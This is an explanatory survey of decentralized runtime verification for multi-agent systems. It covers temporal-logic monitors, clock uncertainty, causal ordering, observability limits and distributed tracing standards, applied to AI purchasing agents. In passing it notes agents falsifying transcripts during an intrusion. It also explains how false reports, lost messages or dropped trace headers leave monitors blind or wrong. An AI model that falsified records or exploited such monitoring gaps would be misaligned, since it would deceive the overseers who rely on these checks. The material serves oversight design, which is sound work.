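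The local monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as the central design on the random formulas, and between 4% and 22% as many on the patterns. In the pattern closest to the payment rule, where one event must precede another, they sent 54 messages on average, compared with 672 for the central design. The average delay was always less than two-thirds of a round.

However, the payment rule worked through above saves no messages. Each monitor sends one message after every quiet round, the same number that the two components would have sent to a central monitor. Some of the savings in the benchmark probably came from its setup, in which the central monitor received reports even from components that a formula didn't mention, and even when nothing had changed.

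Cornebize and Falcone (2014), in *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages*, repeated the comparison with a central monitor that needs less communication because components report only changes. The 2011 algorithm still sent only 32% to 62% as many messages as the central monitor. But its messages were far larger because they contained whole formulas, which grew during the run. For the "one event precedes another" pattern, total traffic was about 8,700 bits, compared with 232 for the central monitor. In one test over 10,000 events, the algorithm sent 367 messages averaging about 59,000 bits each.

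Cornebize and Falcone's alternative replaces the formula with an *automaton*, a diagram of states in which each event moves the system along an arrow to the next state. Each monitor keeps a list of the states the whole system might be in and crosses some off as messages arrive. In the same 10,000-event test, this version sent 3,258 messages, but they totaled less than 60,000 bits. On random formulas, it sent slightly more messages than the central monitor and reached its verdict an average of one to two rounds later. *Efficient Decentralized LTL Monitoring Framework Using Tableau Technique* (Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum, 2018) similarly uses more messages than the 2011 algorithm, but much smaller ones. Its monitors number the parts of the formula in advance and send only a number and a truth value.

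A buyer and a payment service that won't pool their records are probably worried about what the messages disclose, and rarely about bandwidth. Local monitors do little better than a central one at limiting disclosure. After a round without a payment, the payment monitor sends prev(approve) ∨ R, and after a payment it sends prev(approve) alone, so the buyer can tell from the formula's form whether the service paid in that round. Al-Bataineh and Rosenblum use such inferences to save messages. If a monitor that observes only a reports that "a and b" is false, the receiver concludes that a is false. Cornebize and Falcone raise confidentiality as an open problem and ask whether monitors could encode their observations so that only the recipient learns anything from them.

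### Staying silent until something happens

In *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock*, Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019) removed most of the traffic in quiet periods. In their system, each component can change independently at any moment, and messages can arrive late or out of order, but all the monitors read the same clock.

Every monitor holds a copy of the rule's automaton, and for each arrow out of the current state one monitor acts as coordinator. While the coordinator's own part of the arrow's condition is false, the arrow can't apply and the coordinator sends nothing. When its part becomes true, it sends the times when that part was true to another monitor involved in the condition. That monitor takes over as coordinator and removes any times when its own part was false. If a time remains after every monitor's check, the arrow applied at that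 time. The monitors then confirm that no other arrow applied earlier.

For the payment rule, the arrow to "false" requires a payment and no approval. If the buyer's monitor starts as coordinator, it hands over to the payment monitor at once because no approval has come. The payment monitor sends nothing until there is a payment, which may take hours or weeks. It then sends the time of the payment to the buyer's monitor, which checks it against the approvals. Under the 2011 algorithm, the monitors would have exchanged two formulas in every round of that wait.

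Dorosty and colleagues report that local monitors sent up to 60 times fewer messages than a central monitor. That figure comes from the best single run for the most favourable rule, in which a leading drone and ten followers must at some point all be at their destination. The average for that rule was 31 times fewer. For a simple "until" rule with two followers, which is closer to the payment rule, the average was 11 times fewer. For a harder rule, in which the leader must arrive first and then wait for ten followers, the average was about two times fewer, and in the worst run the local monitors sent twice as many messages as the central one. The experiments covered 74 combinations of rule and outcome, with 600 random runs each. They measured messages, not delays, so they don't show how long a payment service would wait for an answer.

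### Where the rule sits

*On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) names three ways monitors can divide the work: orchestration, migration and choreography. Bauer and Falcone's algorithm, worked through above, resembles migration with two copies of the rule moving between monitors.

| Arrangement | On the payment rule | Longest wait for a verdict | Number of messages | Size of each message |
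|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration: one monitor collects everything | Buyer and payment service send all their events to one monitor | Constant | Grows with the number of components | Grows with what the component observes |
| Migration: the rule moves between monitors | The half-checked rule travels between buyer and payment service | Grows with the number of components | Depends on how many copies of the rule are moving | Grows with the square of the number of components |
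| Choreography: a fixed tree of monitors, each checking a part | The buyer's monitor checks for approval and passes its verdict to the payment monitor | Grows with the depth of the tree, and can last the whole run | Grows with the number of links in the tree | Constant |

El-Hokayem and Falcone tested all three arrangements on random rules for systems of three to five components. Orchestration never ran more than one round behind events. Adding components increased the number of messages in the other two arrangements but not in migration. They suggest a central monitor where every component connects to one hub, a travelling rule where the components form a ring, and a tree of monitors where the organization is already hierarchical.

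Choreography looks the most promising between companies, because a monitor can share a verdict without sharing the events behind it. The payment service would receive confirmation that a manager had approved, but not the manager's name or reasons. However, splitting a rule can prevent monitors from reaching a verdict that a single monitor could reach. El-Hokayem and Falcone give the example "a happens infinitely often, and a does not happen infinitely often". This is a contradiction, so a single monitor checking the whole rule can return "false" before any event arrives. If two monitors each check one half, neither can ever reach a verdict, because no finite record can show whether a happens infinitely often.

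A *decentralized specification* gives each part of the system its own rule, and one monitor's rule may refer to another monitor's verdict. Designers can check two properties before the system runs. The first is that every monitor can still reach "true" or "false" from every state, with no circle of monitors waiting for one another. The second is that monitors that depend on each other sit on components that can communicate. For example, a design fails the second check if the payment monitor's rule depends on the verdict from the bearing maker's warehouse, but the warehouse has no connection to the payment service.

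### Honest monitors, reliable messages, shared rounds

El-Hokayem and Falcone assume that no monitor is malicious, that every message eventually arrives and that all components count the same rounds. All three assumptions are reasonable inside a car but doubtful between companies that run AI agents.

A single false message can reverse the verdict in the payment example. If the payment monitor sends prev(approve) ∨ R after round 1, as it would after a quiet round, the buyer's monitor keeps checking R, receives the manager's late approval in round 2 and returns a final "true". A monitor that follows the protocol can still receive false events. For example, a temporal monitor reading the transcripts that agents falsified in the July intrusion would have based its verdicts on the false entries.

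Under Bauer and Falcone's algorithm, a monitor that has sent its formula keeps only the placeholder. If both messages from the same round are lost, no copy of the rule remains, and neither monitor ever reports anything. An operator could easily conclude from this that no violation occurred. Cornebize and Falcone's version can handle long breaks in communication, but only if the messages eventually arrive.

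Bauer and Falcone cite communication systems in cars and aircraft as examples of shared rounds, since these systems enforce a common rhythm. Companies have no such system between them. Methods that handle clocks that are out of sync and monitors that fail require weaker verdicts or additional mechanisms.

### Which rules for agents fit

The logic needs basic statements that a program can mark as true or false. Many safety rules for agents, such as "create a backup before changing the database" and "release the money only after the warehouse scan", concern events that a program can check this way, because agents act through tool calls that leave structured records. Someone still has to choose the right event. If the buyer's engineers define "dispatch" as the arrival of the sales agent's notice, a monitor will return "true" once the notice arrives, even if the lorry hasn't left.

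The formula (¬pay) U approve also doesn't refer to a particular order. After one approval, the verdict stays "true" and every later payment passes. A useful version needs a separate copy of the rule for each order, and the two monitors must agree on which payment belongs to which approval. This is the linkage problem again, and temporal logic doesn't solve it. The rule also wouldn't catch the two €9,000 orders that together exceed the limit, because that requires adding up amounts across records. Logics with variables and sums can express such rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic with variables and time limits on records of agents' tool calls from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC.

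Other rules depend on meaning. "Do not coordinate with other agents without permission" requires someone to decide which messages count as coordination, and "do not cheat on the tests" requires a judgment about code. Rules about an agent's intentions suit this kind of monitoring least. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) notes that a monitor has access only to a model's outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities.

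A second language model can make such judgments and pass the results to a temporal monitor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system called TemporalGuard that translates the messages in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks rules about their order. This extends the method to many more rules, but it also makes mistakes more serious. Verdicts of "true" and "false" are final, so if the model misreads one polite reply as an approval, the monitor can settle on a wrong verdict and never revise it. The survey also notes that the simple logic can express "an alarm fires within k steps" but not a limit on the rate of false alarms, which again needs arithmetic.

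### Temporal monitors on language-model agents

The strongest reported result comes from *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), which presents a system called Agent-C. Developers use a small special-purpose language to write rules about the order of actions, and Agent-C enforces them while the model is producing its output, so the agent can't issue a call that would break one. Across several benchmarks and model sizes, agents followed the rules in 100% of cases, caused no harm, and completed at least as much of their work as under existing guardrails. A method that blocks every forbidden output should produce perfect compliance, so the finding that the agents remained useful is more informative. Only someone who controls the model's output can use the method, so the pump manufacturer could apply it to its own purchasing agent but not to the supplier's sales agent.

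*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, a system that monitors agents from the outside. It collects events from an agent's workflow and its MCP and A2A traffic, then gives each monitor only the fields it needs. In the main example, an agent repairs computer systems after an incident. A temporal monitor checks that an approval and a recent backup came before the repair, while an ordinary program checks the destination and content of the agent's report. In a controlled experiment, Ferrando found that both were needed to cover the chosen requirements.

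Ferrando also gives an exact test of whether a monitor receives enough information: any two histories that look the same to the monitor must require the same answer. If they don't, no monitor restricted to that view can be right about both. Even filtering that seems harmless can fail this test. If a rule accepts an approval only within the last six events, and someone filters out routine diagnostics to save space, an old approval can look recent.

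Ferrando requires the "approve" event to come from the system where the manager clicks the button and to identify the task it covers. A model's statement that someone has approved an action doesn't count as evidence of approval.

The monitors in the worked example report a bad payment one round after the money has gone. Ferrando shows that to prevent this, every payment must pass through a point that can hold it. That point must handle payments one at a time, wait for the monitor's answer, and refuse the payment if the answer is "no" or never comes. In the purchase, only the payment service can do this. A buyer that learns of a payment through an A2A status update can complain or ask for a refund, but it can't stop the payment. However, if the rule forbids even requesting an unapproved payment, one refused request leaves the monitor at "false" permanently, and a system that blocks on every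 "false" will then refuse valid payments too. Ferrando recommends keeping a record of attempts for auditors and a separate record of completed payments for deciding whether the next payment may go ahead.

AgenticRV sends every event through one central layer that fixes their order. Reconstructing traces spread over several systems is outside its scope. El-Hokayem and Falcone call this arrangement orchestration, and it requires the most trust from companies with private logs. *SoK* mentions work on logics for agent workflows that span several machines, in which rules refer to what could have caused an event instead of to a shared count of rounds.

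## Monitoring a trade across two blockchains without a shared clock

Bauer and Falcone's monitors all count the same rounds, but separate companies have only their own clocks. Small disagreements between those clocks can change a monitor's verdict even when it has every record in full. Trades between blockchains isolate this problem well. A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a *smart contract* is a program on it that moves assets automatically when preset conditions are met. Anyone can read the whole ledger of a public blockchain, so no party's log is missing or secret, and the main open question is when each event happened. Ganguly, Xue and colleagues (2022) built a monitor for such trades in *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols*.

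### A swap in six steps

Alice holds 100 tokens on the "apricot" chain and wants to exchange them for Bob's 100 tokens on the "banana" chain. If she locks up her tokens and Bob then abandons the trade, she can't use them until the contract returns them. In the *hedged* swap that Ganguly and colleagues tested, each side first deposits a small premium to compensate the other if the trade fails.

Both contracts also hold the *hash* of a secret that only Alice knows. Anyone can check a proposed secret against the hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the hash. Each contract releases its locked tokens to the other party in return for the secret.

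| Deadline | Step | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Alice deposits a premium of 2 tokens | Banana |
| 2Δ | Bob deposits a premium of 1 token | Apricot |
| 3Δ | Alice locks her 100 tokens | Apricot |
| 4Δ | Bob locks his 100 tokens | Banana |
| 5Δ | Alice submits the secret and collects Bob's tokens | Banana |
| 6Δ | Bob submits the same secret and collects Alice's tokens | Apricot |

Δ is the longest time a party should need to notice a change on one chain and respond on the other. Alice's submission in the fifth step makes the secret public, and Bob needs the secret for the sixth. If Bob collects first, the secret has leaked, and Alice may lose her tokens without getting Bob's.

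Ganguly and colleagues write the rule in *metric temporal logic*, which adds time limits to the "until" of linear temporal logic:

(¬Bob collects) U[0,8) (Alice collects)

Alice must collect less than eight time units after the start, and Bob must not collect before she does. Each contract can enforce the order of the steps on its own chain. But the apricot chain records only Bob's collection and the banana chain records only Alice's, so neither record alone is enough to check the rule. A monitor that reads both ledgers gets both timestamps, but they come from different clocks.

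### Two timestamps, two verdicts

Suppose the banana chain stamps Alice's collection with time 4 and the apricot chain stamps Bob's with time 5. Each stamp may be off by one unit either way, so Alice collected at 3, 4 or 5 and Bob at 4, 5 or 6, which gives nine possible combinations.

| Alice's true time | Bob's true time | Possible order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 5 or 6 | Alice first | True |
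| 4 | 4 | Either | True or false |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | Alice first | True |
| 5 | 4 | Bob first | False |
| 5 | 5 | Either | True or false |
| 5 | 6 | Alice first | True |

The monitor returns the set {true, false}. Later events could resolve the "undecided" of the previous section, but not this result, because both parties have already collected and nothing that happens afterwards will reveal who went first. "True" is not more probable just because it appears more often in the table, since a limit on clock error doesn't determine how likely each error is.

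The result would be certain if the two timestamps were further apart. If the apricot chain had stamped Bob's collection with 7, his earliest possible time would be 6, which is after Alice's latest, so the only possible result would be "true". Clock error can also make it unclear whether a deadline was met. If the banana chain stamps Alice's collection with 7, the true time may be 8, which is too late, so "false" is possible even if Bob never collects.

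### Searching the orders without listing them

The monitor that Ganguly and colleagues designed receives every event from every chain. They assume that no process fails, that messages arrive intact and in order, and that any two clocks differ by less than a known limit, ε. Ordinary clock synchronization over the internet can provide such a limit. With ε set to 2, each timestamp has the same one-unit margin as in the example above.

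Ganguly and colleagues use an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions, because the list of possible event orders soon becomes too long to check one by one. The conditions require each event's true time to lie within its margin, events on one chain to keep their recorded order, and every message to leave before it arrives. The monitor uses the solver to look for an arrangement of events that also satisfies the rule, then for one that breaks it. One example of each is enough to show that both verdicts are possible.

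To keep the searches small, the monitor cuts the record into segments and rewrites the rule after each one, much as Bauer and Falcone's monitors do after each round. Uncertain timing can leave it with several versions of the rule at once. In one example from the study, the monitor can't tell exactly when the two premiums arrived, so it keeps one version in which Alice has four units left to collect and another in which she has three. After the next segment, the first version evaluates to "true" and the second to "false". Each segment also repeats events from the last ε before its start, because clock differences leave it unclear which side of the cut they belong on.

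### How the cost grows

Ganguly and colleagues first measured running time on three standard models of timed systems, which represent trains sharing a bridge, processes competing for a resource, and people exchanging secrets. In their base case, two processes ran for two seconds with ten events per second in each and a clock error limit of 15 milliseconds.

Running time grew exponentially with the clock error, because more pairs of events lost a definite order. It also grew exponentially with the event rate, and more steeply when there were more processes. Cutting the record into more segments reduced running time until the fixed time needed to set up each search outweighed the time saved. The base case was easy, since successive events in a process were 100 milliseconds apart, more than six times the clock error. Teams of agents that write to shared files many times a second would produce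 far more pairs of events whose order is uncertain.

The researchers generated 1,024 logs of the swap. Each of the two contracts could complete zero to three of its steps, which gives 16 combinations, and each of the six steps could be on time or late, which gives 64. They also generated 4,096 logs of a three-party swap and 3,888 of an auction. The monitor checked whether the trade finished on time, whether a party that followed the protocol avoided a loss, and whether it received a premium when its locked assets came back unsold.

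When the clock error was about as large as Δ or larger, the monitor returned both "true" and "false". Ganguly and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose deadlines well above the clock error. The advice also applies to agents, since a rule that a payment must follow an approval within one second is useless between companies whose clocks may differ by a second. The contracts all ran on one simulated chain, with Δ set to half a second, so the experiments test the analysis and not the behaviour of two live blockchains. They also leave out the overhead of collecting the events.

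Exact monitoring methods take a lot of computation, so *Approximate distributed monitoring under partial synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approximate method that gives up some precision for speed.

### Order from messages

A monitor can also establish the order of events without better clocks. If Bob's software reliably records that it copied the secret from Alice's transaction on the banana chain, then Alice collected before Bob, regardless of the timestamps.

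Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition. Event a *happened before* event b in any of three cases:

- a and b belong to the same process, and a comes first.
- a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from a to b.

Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, so neither could have influenced the other. Happened-before is a *partial* order because it does not rank concurrent events.

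In the bearing purchase, sending the dispatch notice happened before releasing the money, because a chain of messages leads from one to the other. No message led from the warehouse scan to the release or back, so those two events are concurrent in Lamport's sense, even in the version where the lorry left six hours and forty minutes after the payment. Physical clocks can easily order the events in that version, since no plausible clock error could move 16:40 to before 10:00. Clocks are more useful when no message connects two events, though messages are more useful when the events are close together in time.

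Lamport also describes *logical clocks*, which are counters. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current number to every message. A process that receives a message moves its own counter past that number. If one event happened before another, it has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened first, because concurrent events can also get different numbers. Lamport sorts all events by number and breaks ties with an arbitrary ranking of the processes. This gives computers one agreed sequence, which is enough to decide which of them uses a shared resource next, but an auditor who mistook it for the real sequence could accuse the wrong party.

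### "Possibly" and "definitely"

Many rules concern the state of a whole system at one moment, such as "the two agents never hold more than €10,000 in open orders between them". A *global state* combines one local state from each process. It is *consistent* if, for every event it includes, it also includes everything that happened before that event. A global state that includes the receipt of a message but not its sending is inconsistent, and the system can't have been in it.

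If we consider only the two collections, the swap has four global states: neither party has collected, only Alice has, only Bob has, or both have. If the collections are concurrent, all four states are consistent. Every execution starts in "neither" and ends in "both", but some pass through "only Alice" and others through "only Bob".

*Consistent Detection of Global Predicates* (Cooper and Marzullo, 1991) distinguishes two claims that a monitor can make about a condition. The condition *possibly* held if at least one execution consistent with the records passes through a state where it is true, and *definitely* held if every such execution does. In this trade, "only Bob has collected" possibly held. "Exactly one of them has collected" definitely held, although the monitor can't determine which one. If a record shows that Bob copied the secret from Alice's transaction, no consistent execution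 includes a state where only Bob has collected, so the monitor can rule out a violation.

Whether a monitor should act on a possible violation or wait for a definite one depends on the harm a mistake would do. Cooper and Marzullo wrote about debugging, where a possible error almost certainly indicates a bug even if it didn't occur in that run. A payment service that blocks whenever a violation is possible will stop some valid payments, while one that waits for a definite violation will let some bad ones through. Cooper and Marzullo also offer a third test, *currently*, which establishes that a condition holds now. It requires a process to notify the monitor and wait before taking any step that could make the condition false. This takes little computing, but the waiting can change how the observed system behaves.

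The first two tests become expensive because of the number of global states. *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection* (2020) gives the upper limit for n processes with m local states each as m to the power n. The system reaches the limit if the processes never communicate:

| Processes | 10 local states each | 20 local states each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3.2 million |
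| 10 | 10 billion | About 10 trillion |

Ten thousand agents that never exchanged messages and had only two states each would have 2^10,000 possible global states, a number with 3,011 digits. The number of possible orders of events grows even faster. Two independent logs with nine events each allow 100 global states but 48,620 orders, so Cooper and Marzullo's algorithms have far less to check because they work through states instead of orders.

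Messages between processes reduce the number of global states to check by making some of them inconsistent. Processes can reduce it further by reporting only the events that might affect the condition. A monitor doesn't need to enumerate global states if the condition joins one local requirement per process with "and", such as "every agent is idle". It only has to find a local state in each process that meets the requirement, such that all of these states are concurrent. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* redefines "possibly" and "definitely" for clocks that roughly agree, and finds that detection then takes less work, under reasonable assumptions, than it does with the happened-before relation.

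### When complete logs still can't decide

Before anyone builds a monitor, it is worth asking whether the records could ever settle the rule. Tripakis named the relevant property *joint observability*, and Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, state it exactly. Let L be the set of traces the system can produce and K the acceptable ones among them. Each of n observers records only certain kinds of event, so its local view of a trace t is what remains after deleting all the others. Write that view as Pᵢ(t). K is jointly observable if some function f satisfies, for every trace t in L:

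t is in K if and only if f(P₁(t), …, Pₙ(t)) = 1

Equivalently, whenever one trace is acceptable and another is not, at least one observer's local view differs between them. This condition extends Ferrando's test for a single monitor to several observers.

*Distributed Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2004) gives the smallest example. A system can produce two traces, ab and ba, and only ab is acceptable. One observer records a and the other records b. Either trace leaves one a in the first log and one b in the second, so an analyst with both logs and unlimited time and computing power still can't determine which trace occurred. If a is a manager's approval and b is a payment, this is the payment rule without the round numbers. The remedy is to record information about the order when the events occur, using sufficiently accurate timestamps, a message from one side to the other, or one observer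 that records both events.

Some rules can be checked without knowing the order of events. Tripakis and Rudie describe a system that produces ab any number of times and may then produce extra b's, which are unacceptable. Here a is again an approval and b is a payment. After the trace abb, the buyer's log has one approval, as it would after the acceptable trace ab, and the payment service's log has two payments, as it would after the acceptable trace abab. Neither party can recognize the violation alone, but they can if they compare totals, because there are two payments and only one approval. Each party has to share only one number, and neither has to reveal who was paid or when.

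### What Tripakis's theorem rules out

*Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control* (Tripakis, 2001) proves that no program can determine, for every system, rule and division of events among two or more observers, whether the rule is jointly observable. This holds even when simple finite-state machines describe both the system and the rule. For a single observer, a program can always determine the answer.

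Tripakis's proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether a set of tiles, each with one word on the top and another on the bottom, can be arranged in a sequence, with repeats allowed, that spells the same text along both rows. No program can answer this for every set of tiles. A general test for joint observability could, so no such test can exist. The obstacle, as Giua, Mahulea and Seatzu (2018) also note, is that traces can be arbitrarily long. A program can check longer and longer pairs of traces and will eventually find a confusable pair if there is one, but if there is none, the search may never end.

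The theorem rules out a test that works for every system, but it doesn't make any particular system impossible to analyze. The question about ab and ba, for example, took one comparison. A purchase with at most fifty events has a finite number of traces, so a program can in principle compare every pair.

Tripakis also found a large class of systems for which the test works. In these systems, if no single observer records both of two neighbouring events, the system could also have produced them in the opposite order. Components that run independently often behave this way, as does any system the observers know nothing about in advance. For these systems, a rule is jointly observable exactly when swapping such neighbours never changes the correct verdict and one observer with all the logged events in order could decide it. Swapping an approval and a payment in separate logs changes the verdict,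 so observers can't decide the payment rule from logs that don't show which came first.

Tripakis and Rudie propose a stricter condition, "at least one can tell", which a program can always check. For every trace, at least one observer must be able to determine from its own log whether the trace was acceptable. The example with extra payments fails this condition, although comparing totals works there. A design that meets the condition needs no central analyst, and each observer needs only finite memory.

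The difficulty remains even if the observers send the analyst less than the full logs they hand over in the 2001 result. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) lets each of two observers send a single bit, and the system's final answer is "acceptable" exactly when the bits differ. No program can determine for every system whether suitable instructions for the observers exist. If the final answer instead combines the bits with "and" or "or", as when one alarm is enough to stop a payment, a program can check the design, although the work grows exponentially with the number of observers. This gives designers a reason to prefer "and" or "or" rules, even though other ways of combining reports might cover more cases.

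### Monitors that crash

All these results assume that every observer delivers its log. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), most research on monitoring distributed systems assumed that no computer crashes and that the network never loses, corrupts, duplicates or reorders messages. If monitors can crash and messages can take any length of time, a monitor that receives no messages from another can't distinguish a crash from a delay. It has to give an opinion based on the records it has so far, which may differ from the opinion of a monitor with more records. *A lower bound on the number of opinions needed* (2020) notes that such disagreements are unavoidable, and that few rules can be checked if the only possible opinions are "true" and "false".

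Suppose a payment needs an approval that nobody has withdrawn. One monitor records payments, a second records approvals and a third records withdrawals. On the payment record alone, the right answer is "false". Adding the approval makes it "true", and adding a withdrawal makes it "false" again. A collector receives one "true" and one "false", without the senders' names. Two different runs could have produced them:

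- The third monitor crashes at the start. The payment monitor answers "false" before the approval record reaches it, and the approval monitor, with both records, answers "true". On the surviving evidence, the right verdict is "true".
- The payment monitor shares its record and crashes before answering. The approval monitor answers "true", and the third monitor, with all three records, answers "false". The right verdict is "false".

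The collector can't tell these runs apart. It could if the monitors gave more detailed opinions, such as "true on two records" and "false on three records", because it could then follow the best-informed monitor. Pierre Fraigniaud, Sergio Rajsbaum and Corentin Travers proved in 2014 that n monitors never need more than n + 1 different opinions, and that some rules need that many. *The Opinion Number of Set-Agreement*, a follow-up by Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and colleagues, gives "perhaps" and "probably true" as examples of the extra opinions.

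Fraigniaud, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2016) extended this work to temporal logic in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*. They showed that monitors using an existing four-valued logic (true, false, presumably true and presumably false) reach inconsistent verdicts on some formulas, and they constructed a family of logics with 2k + 4 values to fix this. A longer version by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues ties the number of values to a formula's *alternation number*, roughly how many times the verdict can flip as evidence accumulates. Six values are enough for a formula whose verdict can flip once or twice, and eight are enough for three or four flips.

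The extra values let the surviving monitors reach a consistent result, but they can't recover observations lost in a crash. This approach also relies on each monitor reporting honestly until it stops. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (2026) covers *Byzantine* faults, in which a participant may send false or contradictory reports.

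## Tracing one request through many services

Messages can establish the order of events without accurate clocks, but only if someone records which message led to which event. *Distributed tracing* creates that record while a system runs. Each request carries an identifier, and every service that handles the request logs the identifier and passes it on with any further calls. Anyone who later collects the logs can use the identifier to join the entries. Engineers developed the technique to find slow servers, so it relies on the services cooperating, usually inside one company.

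### Dapper at Google

In 2010, a single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services built by different teams. An engineer who noticed a slow search often couldn't tell which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google had by then used for over two years to identify the service responsible.

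Dapper's basic record is the *span*, which covers one piece of work and gives its name, start and end. Each span has its own ID and the ID of its *parent*, the span that led to it. The *root span*, where the request began, has no parent. These links connect the spans in a tree, and every span in the tree has the same trace ID. Engineers call the tree a trace, but it covers only one request, whereas "trace" in earlier sections meant everything that happened in the system.

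The IDs that travel with a request are its *trace context*. Google's programs nearly all used the same few libraries to call one another, a uniformity that is rare across separate companies. The Dapper team added the context to those libraries, so most programmers never had to think about it. Only 73 applications, out of thousands, needed manual work to pass the context on correctly. A few other programs communicated through different libraries and didn't support tracing.

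Dapper also used the order of messages to correct for differences between clocks. A server handles a request after the caller sends it and before the caller receives the reply, so those two times set limits on the server's timestamps.

When Dapper traced every request in a web-search cluster, average latency rose by 16.3% and throughput fell by about 1.5%. Tracing one request in 16 added 2.1% to latency, which was within the experiment's margin of error. Google's first version therefore kept about one request in 1,024, a practice called *sampling*. These figures are old, and they come from a service where milliseconds matter. Even then, creating a root span took about 200 nanoseconds, which is negligible compared with a model call that lasts several seconds.

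Dapper recorded the names of the operations that services called but not the data they exchanged, because some of Google's own engineers weren't allowed to see that data. Google could still use the traces to check that applications with sensitive data had no contact with unauthorized parts of the system. A monitor can check such a rule from the shape of the tree alone. Half of Dapper's records reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours, too late to stop a payment.

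### One agent request as a tree

Companies that use different tracing products need a common format for the context. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, supplied one in W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), published on November 23, 2021 as a Recommendation, the consortium's term for a finished standard. It puts the context in an HTTP header called *traceparent*, a line of text sent along with a web request:

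`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | The version of the format |
| Trace ID | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | The same for every span in the trace |
| Parent ID | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's span, which becomes the parent of the next one |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded this request; `00` means it did not |

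Suppose the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent receives a request for 400 bearings. It consults its model, looks up its own stock through a tool server and asks the bearing maker's sales agent for a quote. With short numbers in place of the real span IDs, the tree is:

```
Trace 4bf9
└─ 01 Purchasing agent: buy 400 bearings
   ├─ 02 Call to the buyer's model
   ├─ 03 Call to the stock tool
   │  └─ 04 Tool server: look up stock
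   └─ 05 Call to the sales agent
      └─ 06 Sales agent: prepare a quote
         ├─ 07 Call to the supplier's model
         └─ 08 Price lookup
```

The buyer's software starts span 05 and sends the sales agent a header with trace ID 4bf9 and parent ID 05. The supplier's software reads the header, starts span 06 and records 05 as its parent. When the sales agent calls its own model, the supplier's software keeps the trace ID but changes the parent ID to 07. The buyer records spans 01 to 05 and the supplier records 06 to 08, so anyone assembling the tree has to obtain both sets. Span 02 has nothing below it because the company that runs the model keeps its own records of the call.

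If a server between the two companies removes the header from the call to the sales agent, the supplier's software finds no trace ID and, as the standard directs, creates a new one:

```
Trace 4bf9
└─ 01 Purchasing agent: buy 400 bearings
   ├─ 02 Call to the buyer's model
   ├─ 03 Call to the stock tool
   │  └─ 04 Tool server: look up stock
   └─ 05 Call to the sales agent

Trace c71e
└─ 06 Sales agent: prepare a quote
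   ├─ 07 Call to the supplier's model
   └─ 08 Price lookup
```

All eight spans still exist, but nothing connects the two groups. Neither company can detect the problem from its own log, because span 05 is the same in both cases and span 06 looks like the start of an ordinary request. A lost record would be easier to notice. If the header had arrived and the supplier had then lost span 06, spans 07 and 08 would still have trace ID 4bf9 and would list a parent that nobody could find.

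An analyst could try to match the two trees by their times and contents. Sigelman and colleagues describe tracing systems that infer such links statistically, but these need more data and are less precise. The analyst has only one purchase to work with, and the supplier may have been quoting for several customers in the same second.

Headers do get lost this way. The controller in kagent, a framework for running agents, was dropping the traceparent header from requests on their way to an agent, and syn-zhu proposed a repair in February 2026 (*fix*).

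### How far the agent standards have come

A shared trace ID links records, but a monitor also has to interpret them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides tracing software and *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names for what spans describe. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents, tools and MCP traffic.

These conventions are unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is marked "Development". In 2026 the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release as of August 21 (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Field names also change between versions. In one release, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` as the field for the company behind a model (Greptime, 2026). A monitor that searched for the old name would find nothing in the logs of an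 upgraded agent, and the monitor's operator might conclude that the agent had made no model calls.

The rules for passing trace context are more settled in MCP, which connects agents to tools. The specification of July 28, 2026, described in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), is final and reserves a place for traceparent inside each message. The context can therefore also reach a tool on the agent's own computer, where messages have no HTTP headers. Sending the context is optional, but if a client sends it, it must follow the W3C format.

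Library support for tracing doesn't guarantee that a call is recorded either. In March 2026, Kludex (2026) added spans to MCP's Python library for both ends of a call, but the library discards them unless the user sets up OpenTelemetry. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the Ruby library passes the trace fields through unchanged and leaves the rest to the developer.

The July release also made the trace context more important by removing MCP's session ID, which had marked successive calls as coming from one client. Servers are no longer allowed to assume that two requests are related just because they arrive over the same connection. Request IDs can't link calls either, because a client may reuse an ID as soon as it has the reply. A tool server that needs to link two calls now depends on the trace context or on an identifier that the tool itself issues, such as a basket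 number.

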